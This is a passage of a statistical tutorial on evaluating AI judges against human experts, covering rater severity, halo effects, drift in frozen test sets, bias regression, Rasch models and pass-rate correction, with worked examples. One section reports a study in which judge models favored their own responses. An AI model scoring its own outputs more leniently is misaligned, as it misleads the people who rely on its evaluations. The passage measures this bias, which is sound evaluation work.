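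Another prediction failed. Sunkavalli expected that correcting for severity would change which judges ranked highest by kappa. The correction reversed the order of 16 pairs of judges, but the largest reversal was 0.029, and a reversal would have had to exceed 0.107 to be convincing. Smaller effects on the ranking remain possible.

Severity differed far more between judges than between trained human raters. On the English essays, the two human raters' averages were at most 1% of the scale apart, while the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. Setting the temperature to 0 removed 38% to 100% of the variation between runs, depending on the judge, but changed severity by at most 9 points out of 1,000.

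The audit also measured the halo effect, in which a general impression influences the scores on separate criteria. In the planned comparison, the correlation between criteria that remained after accounting for essay quality averaged 0.26 for the judges, which scored Portuguese essays, and 0.15 for trained humans, who scored English ones. When both scored the same two sets of English essays on the same criteria, the humans showed the stronger halo effect. The judges' medians were 0.19 and 0.37, while the human raters ranged from 0.36 to 0.47 on one set and from 0.53 to 0.59 on the other. Sunkavalli ran this check only after seeing the first result and regards the question as open. Scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the judges' halo effect, from 0.31 to 0.16.

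Re-scoring 20 fixed essays would have detected each of the four larger version shifts at least 86% of the time, while detecting the 19-point shift would have taken about 100. The standard deviation of the difference between versions ranged from 47 to 104 points, so by the formula above, a team needs between 7 and 34 essays to detect a 50-point shift. Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removed the false 133-point drop on average, though a single calibration could still be off by about 13 points.

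Partway through the study, the provider cut off access to Sonnet 4. A team should therefore store a judge's scores on the frozen set while the model is still available. All the models ran on one hosting platform, so some of the shifts may come from the platform's software rather than the models.

### Telling judge drift from expert drift

If the gap between the judge and the experts changes, the team can rerun the judge on the frozen set and have the original experts re-score part of it without seeing their old scores.

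| Judge on the frozen set | Experts on the frozen set | Gap on new answers | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.3 higher | 0.3 wider | The experts became more lenient |
| 0.3 lower | No change | 0.3 wider | The judge became harsher |
| No change | No change | 0.3 wider | The judge handles the new answers differently |
| 0.3 lower | 0.3 lower | No change | Both became harsher |

When the experts and the judge both become harsher, their agreement looks as good as before. This could easily happen if the team keeps editing the judge's prompt to match the experts' latest scores.

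### How a frozen set wears out

Experts start to recognize answers they have seen several times and repeat their old scores from memory. The team also tunes the judge to the answers it reuses. If it tries 20 equally good prompts on the same 200 answers and keeps the best, the judge's correlation with the experts could look about 0.07 too high. And if the answers are public, a new model's training data may include them. Sunkavalli checked for this by giving the judges the first 150 words of essays and asking them to continue. None showed signs of having memorized the essays, but the test detects only word-for-word memorization.

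Even a secret set becomes outdated. Its answers stop resembling those of newer systems, and a medical answer that deserved a 5 last year may be wrong under new guidelines. The team should remove answers whose stored scores are no longer correct and record why.

One solution is to replace a fifth of the set every few months, with the current experts and judge scoring the new answers before the team removes the old ones. Each replacement adds some error to comparisons with the original scale. If each adds a standard error of 0.05 points, eight replacements give a standard error of 0.05 × √8 = 0.14 points. A small permanent core of answers is therefore worth keeping, with the team using it rarely and never consulting it when editing the prompt.

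## Find systematic errors and correct for them

A judge can score consistently, agree well with the experts and still be biased, because any error the experts share counts as part of the true score. Recruiting more experts of the same kind doesn't help, since their average contains the same error.

A bias that only the judge has is easier to find, but it may barely lower the judge's correlation with the experts' average. Suppose the judge in the invented project adds 0.15 points for each standard deviation of extra length, and length is unrelated to quality. This bias would lower the correlation only from 0.73 to 0.70. But if a new system writes answers two standard deviations longer, the judge will score it 0.3 points higher for length alone.

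### Regressing the difference

To look for such a bias, the team subtracts the experts' average from the judge's score for each answer and regresses the difference on features of the answer:

$$M_i - \bar Y_i = b_0 + b_1\,\text{length}_i + b_2\,\text{new system}_i + \dots + \text{error}_i$$

The regression uses the difference because long answers may really be better, in which case the experts score them higher too. The regression can also include topic or user group. In the invented project, the differences have a standard deviation of about 0.57 points. With 200 answers, an estimated length effect of 0.15 has a 95% interval of about 0.07 to 0.23. Small groups give much wider intervals. If only 20 of the 200 answers come from the new system, the margin for $b_2$ is ±0.26, so an estimate near zero doesn't rule out a bias of a quarter of a point.

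The regression can also show a bias that doesn't exist. The judge's scores rise only 0.62 points for each point of true score, so it underrates good answers and overrates bad ones. If longer answers tend to be better (a correlation of 0.3), the regression will show a length effect of about −0.08 even though length doesn't affect the judge's scores. The team can avoid this by dividing each score's distance from the judge's average by 0.62 before running the regression. The 0.62 is the slope, calculated as the covariance between the judge's scores and the experts' average, divided by the true-score variance.

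An experiment is better evidence than a regression, because the team changes one feature and leaves the rest alone. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tests eight judges by reversing the order of two answers and by padding answers with harmless text. Reversing the order changed 32% of verdicts from the weakest judge, a small Qwen model, and 12% to 15% of those from the MiniMax models. The measure of bias toward padded answers fell from 0.55 to about 0.13. The team could also show padded answers to some experts and the originals to others. This could reveal a bias that the judge and the experts share, which the regression can't.

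Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. By the formula in the same paper, a majority vote of three judges that are each right 80% of the time would be right 90% of the time if their errors were independent, but only 82% of the time if their errors correlated at 0.5.

### Two clinicians and four judges

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026), four AI models answered medical conversations from which Afrasyab had deleted the second half of the user's last message. A good response would acknowledge the gap, express uncertainty or ask a question. The same four models then judged all the responses. Two independent clinicians, O and G, rated a sample of 50 responses without knowing which model had written each one or what the judges had decided.

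The clinicians agreed on 74% of the responses, with a kappa of only 0.47. O approved 52% and G approved 70%. The table shows how far each judge's approval rate was from the clinicians' rates, in percentage points with 95% intervals.

| Judge | Approved | Difference from O | Difference from G |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | +32 (18 to 46) | +14 (4 to 26) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | +28 (13 to 42) | +10 (−2 to 22) |
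| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | +20 (6 to 35) | +2 (−13 to 18) |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | +14 (2 to 27) | −4 (−18 to 9) |

All four judges are too permissive when O is the reference, but only GPT-5.5 clearly is when G is the reference. G is also 18 points too permissive by O's standard, a larger gap than Grok's. Agreement among the judges doesn't resolve this either, since O rejected about a quarter of the 31 responses that all four approved.

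Afrasyab suggests the clinicians may hold different but defensible policies. One may want the model to ask before advising, while the other accepts conditional advice that admits uncertainty. The test cases also contributed to the problem. Afrasyab audited the 33 shortened prompts behind the 50 responses and found that 14 could still be answered as they stood and seven were rewriting or administrative tasks.

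The study also shows how to separate a judge's general leniency from favoritism toward its own responses. GPT-5.5 approved 86% of its own responses, while the other judges approved 70% of them on average. But GPT-5.5 was also more lenient toward the other models, and subtracting that leniency reduces the gap from 16 points to 11. A regression with terms for each judge and each responding model found that the four judges together favored their own responses (p = 0.04). That is the smallest p-value the test could give, since there are only 24 ways to pair four judges with four models. For GPT-5.5 alone, the interval included zero.

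### Many-facet Rasch models

If some answers get a harsher panel than others, a many-facet Rasch model can correct for this by estimating the quality of the answers and the severity of the experts together. For answer $i$, expert $e$ and criterion $c$, the model is

$$\log\frac{P(X_{iec}=k)}{P(X_{iec}=k-1)} = \eta_i - \alpha_e - \delta_c - \tau_k$$

The left side is the log-odds of a score of $k$ rather than the score just below it. The right side contains the answer's quality $\eta_i$, the expert's severity $\alpha_e$, the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion $\delta_c$, and the threshold $\tau_k$ for moving up to a score of $k$. All four are on the same scale, so a harsher expert has the same effect as a slightly worse answer.

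Suppose there is one criterion, with $\delta_c$ set to zero, and the thresholds for scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5 are −3, −1, 1 and 3. Only two harsh experts, each with a severity of 1, rated answer P, and both gave it a 3. Two experts of average severity, 0, each gave answer Q a 3. The raw averages are equal, but the model's expected score is 3 when quality equals severity, so the estimated quality is 1 for P and 0 for Q. An average expert would be equally likely to give P a 3 or a 4, and P's expected score from that expert is 3.5, half a point above Q's.

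We have to estimate the severity of 1 from other answers that both the harsh and the average experts rated. The estimate for P is also rough, since it depends on two ratings.

The thresholds can also be used to check the scale itself. If the threshold for a 4 is lower than the threshold for a 3, then a 3 is never the most likely score, whatever the quality of the answer. *Rating the Raters* reports disordered thresholds for nine AI models that rated hate speech. On the question about violence, the thresholds had no clear order, although the AI models agreed well with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76). The usual remedy is to merge neighboring scores. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits separate Rasch models to human and AI raters, and checks how well each Rasch model predicts the ratings and whether the raters used all five scores.

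### Correcting ratings of summaries

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied a many-facet Rasch model to 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had collected for an earlier study. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of news articles for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 sources, including AI models and human writers. Agreement between raters, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.31 to 0.50.

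Because each rater had separate thresholds, the model could also detect raters who avoided the ends of the scale. One rater, R10, was both harsh and reluctant to use extreme scores. T5 had the highest raw average of the AI models, followed by a model trained on news summaries. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both and above the human-written summaries.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some models had looked strong only because lenient raters scored them. But rater severity probably does not explain much of the change in ranking, because most raters scored all 19 summaries of an article, so a harsh rater would have lowered every source's average by a similar amount. The researchers also fitted their statistical model separately for each source, after a joint version failed. Separate fits have no common zero point unless the researchers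 impose one, so comparing sources is risky. Part of the reordering also appeared in a simpler model with no rater effects. The researchers call the study a proof of concept, and it is better evidence that the method can find unusual raters than that the new ranking is right.

### Modeling the gap between people and judges

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, extend the regression to ordered scores and verdicts on pairs. Their method, Bridge, assumes that human ratings depend on a hidden score $Z^H$, and that the judge's hidden score $Z^J$ is a stretched version of it plus the effects of some features $X$:

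$$Z^J = \beta Z^H + \gamma^\top X$$

To fit the model, they first estimate how likely the judge is to give each possible score, either from its output probabilities or by running it 50 times. They convert these probabilities into $Z^J$ and then predict the human ratings from $Z^J$ and the features. Each $\gamma$ has a confidence interval and a p-value adjusted for the number of features tested.

Bridge was applied to six judges, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 8B, on two datasets: BigGen Bench, where people rated single answers, and Chatbot Arena, where users chose between two. All six judges gave less weight to length than people did, with coefficients per standard deviation of length from −0.39 to −0.83 on BigGen Bench and from −0.54 to −2.05 on Chatbot Arena. On Chatbot Arena, the judges also gave less weight to creativity and engagement, and more to bold text. The gaps were not significant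 for technical questions alone, though that sample was smaller.

The length result contradicts the common finding that AI judges favor long answers. This may be partly because the statistical model has no term for random errors by the judge. As in the regression above, a judge that misses some of what makes an answer good will seem to undervalue anything correlated with quality. GPT-4.1-nano had the largest length gap on both datasets and the much stronger GPT-4.1 had the smallest, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that the coefficients are associations and depend on the statistical model being roughly right.

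Bridge can also correct the judge's scores. Trained on 20 to 320 human ratings, it brought the judges' predicted probabilities closer to the human ratings on both datasets. Most of the gain came from rescaling without any features, so a team with few labels can start with that.

### When adjustment removes real disagreement

A severity correction assumes that an expert is equally strict with every answer. The assumption fails if severity changes over time or depends on who is being rated, as in Hardy's study, where it differed by teachers' race. The correction also doesn't remove most of the disagreement. In the invented project, severity accounts for 0.10 of the 0.50 in error variance, while lasting disagreements about particular answers account for 0.25.

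Correcting for severity also requires choosing a standard. Rasch software usually sets the average severity to zero, which makes the panel's average the standard. If the team corrected clinicians O and G this way, both would approve about 61% of the responses, and Grok would look nearly perfect at 66%. But neither clinician holds that standard. If O is strict because confident advice on incomplete information can hurt someone, the correction would hide O's warning about that risk.

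Correcting for severity is reasonable if the experts accept the same rubric and one simply gives lower scores. If their written reasons show that they want different things from an answer, the team should report results against each standard, or choose one and say so. Correcting a judge toward the experts improves it only where the experts are right. If they overrate long answers, correcting the judge with Bridge will make it overrate them too.

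### Correcting a pass rate

Many projects need only the share of answers that are acceptable. A judge's pass rate is a biased estimate of this share, because the judge passes some bad answers and fails some good ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening in 1978. It uses the judge's sensitivity $q_1$, the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity $q_0$, the share of bad answers it fails. If the true pass rate is $\theta$, the judge passes a share

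$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p - (1-\hat q_0)}{\hat q_1 - (1-\hat q_0)}$$

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and half of the answers are good. It passes 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% of the answers, and the correction gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50. Without the correction, this judge overstates any true pass rate below 75% and understates any above it. It also shrinks the measured gap between two systems to 60% of its true size.

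The interval has to include the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. With $n$ new answers, and $m_1$ good and $m_0$ bad answers in the calibration set, the variance is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{\bigl(q_1-(1-q_0)\bigr)^2}$$

With 1,000 new answers and 100 calibration answers of each kind, the margin is ±0.10. The published interval also adds a few artificial observations to each count to improve accuracy in small samples, and here it runs from 0.39 to 0.60. An interval that didn't account for the judge's errors would run from 0.57 to 0.63 and miss the true value.

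Judging more answers would narrow the margin only to ±0.09. Ignoring the judge and having experts label 200 random answers from the new set would narrow it to ±0.07. Human labels alone often work better than using a judge. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges beat human labels alone on Chatbot Arena, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested 56 pairs of judge and judged model on each of two exam benchmarks. Even under ideal conditions, using the judge would have saved human labels for six pairs on the first benchmark and none on the second.

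The correction saves more if the team can measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them on many sets. It remains valid when the share of good answers changes, as long as the error rates stay the same, but these rates often differ between systems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge. The denominator of the correction, $q_1 - (1-q_0)$, was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. A small denominator magnifies every error. In one comparison, sharing error rates between the two models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

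The team should therefore measure the judge's error rates separately for each system, at least until it knows they are similar. If the error rates depend on answer length, the team can correct short and long answers separately and combine the results. Fiedler also tested an alternative, PPI++. This method starts with the experts' pass rate on a calibration sample and adjusts it by part of the difference between the judge's pass rates on the new answers and on that sample. PPI++ was more stable with weak judges, but it needs a calibration sample that resembles the new answers and becomes biased if the true pass rates of the two sets differ.

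### When the experts are wrong too

Lee and colleagues treat the experts' labels as correct. Suppose instead that the experts mislabel 10% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, and that their errors are unrelated to the judge's. The team measures the same judge on a calibration set with equal numbers of good and bad answers. The experts approve half of the answers, but a tenth of those are actually bad, so the measured sensitivity is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. Similarly, the measured specificity is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64.

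The team then uses these figures on a new set with a true pass rate of 0.80. The judge passes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%, and the correction gives

$$\frac{0.78 - 0.36}{0.84 - 0.36} = 0.875$$

The uncorrected 0.78 was closer to the truth. The experts would have reported 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so 0.875 is also a poor estimate of their verdict.

The measured error rates depend on the mix of answers. In a set where 80% of answers are good, a smaller share of the experts' approvals and a larger share of their rejections are mistakes. The same judge's measured rates would then be 0.88 and 0.52, and the correction would give 0.74. If the team only wants to predict the experts' verdict, it doesn't need to correct for the experts' errors, but it must calibrate on a mix of answers similar to the one it will evaluate. If it wants the true pass rate, it must correct for those errors.

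### Remedies for expert error

The simplest remedy is to have several experts grade each answer. If three experts err independently, their majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. The judge's measured rates are then 0.88 and 0.68, and the corrected estimate falls from 0.875 to 0.82, or to 0.81 with five experts. The gain is smaller if the same difficult answers mislead several experts.

The team can also model the experts' errors. On the balanced set, the judge and an expert both approve 42% of answers, and the judge alone approves 18%. Choi, Kuai and colleagues show that known expert error rates are enough to recover the judge's own:

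$$\begin{pmatrix}0.42\\0.18\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.9 & 0.1\\0.1 & 0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5\,q_1\\0.5\,(1-q_0)\end{pmatrix}$$

The solution is a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, which gives a corrected pass rate of 0.80. To find the experts' error rates, the team needs some answers whose correctness it can establish another way, such as by checking every claim against sources. With only one label per answer and unknown error rates, no calculation can recover the true pass rate.

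Agreement between experts gives a rough estimate of their error rate. If two experts each err independently at the same rate $\epsilon$ on good and bad answers, they agree on a share $A = (1-\epsilon)^2 + \epsilon^2$, so 82% agreement implies a 10% error rate. The two clinicians' 74% agreement would imply about 15%. But experts with equal error rates should approve about the same share of responses, and O's and G's approval rates differed by 18 points, so this model doesn't describe them well. Treating their difference as error would also assume that one of the two policies is a mistake.

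All of these corrections assume that the judge and the experts make unrelated mistakes. If the experts are wrong 10% of the time, a judge that copied them exactly would appear perfect but would also be wrong 10% of the time. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) drops this assumption and calculates the range of error rates that fit the data. For example, a rapid COVID test missed 15.4% of the cases found by a laboratory test. If the laboratory test catches 90% of infections and gives no false positives, the rapid test missed between 20% and 23.9% of infections.

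If the experts' error rates are known to be 10%, the same reasoning allows the judge's sensitivity on the balanced set to be anywhere from 0.74 to 0.94, with its specificity 0.20 lower in each case. The true pass rate of the new set could then be anything from 0.76 to 1. Obradović also considers the case in which two tests tend to make the same mistakes, which is plausible for a judge that learned from expert writing. If the judge repeats an expert's error more often than not, its true sensitivity and specificity are at most the measured 0.84 and 0.64. If the resulting range is too wide for the team's decision, checking a smaller number of answers thoroughly would narrow it much more than labeling more answers in the same way, which would have little effect.
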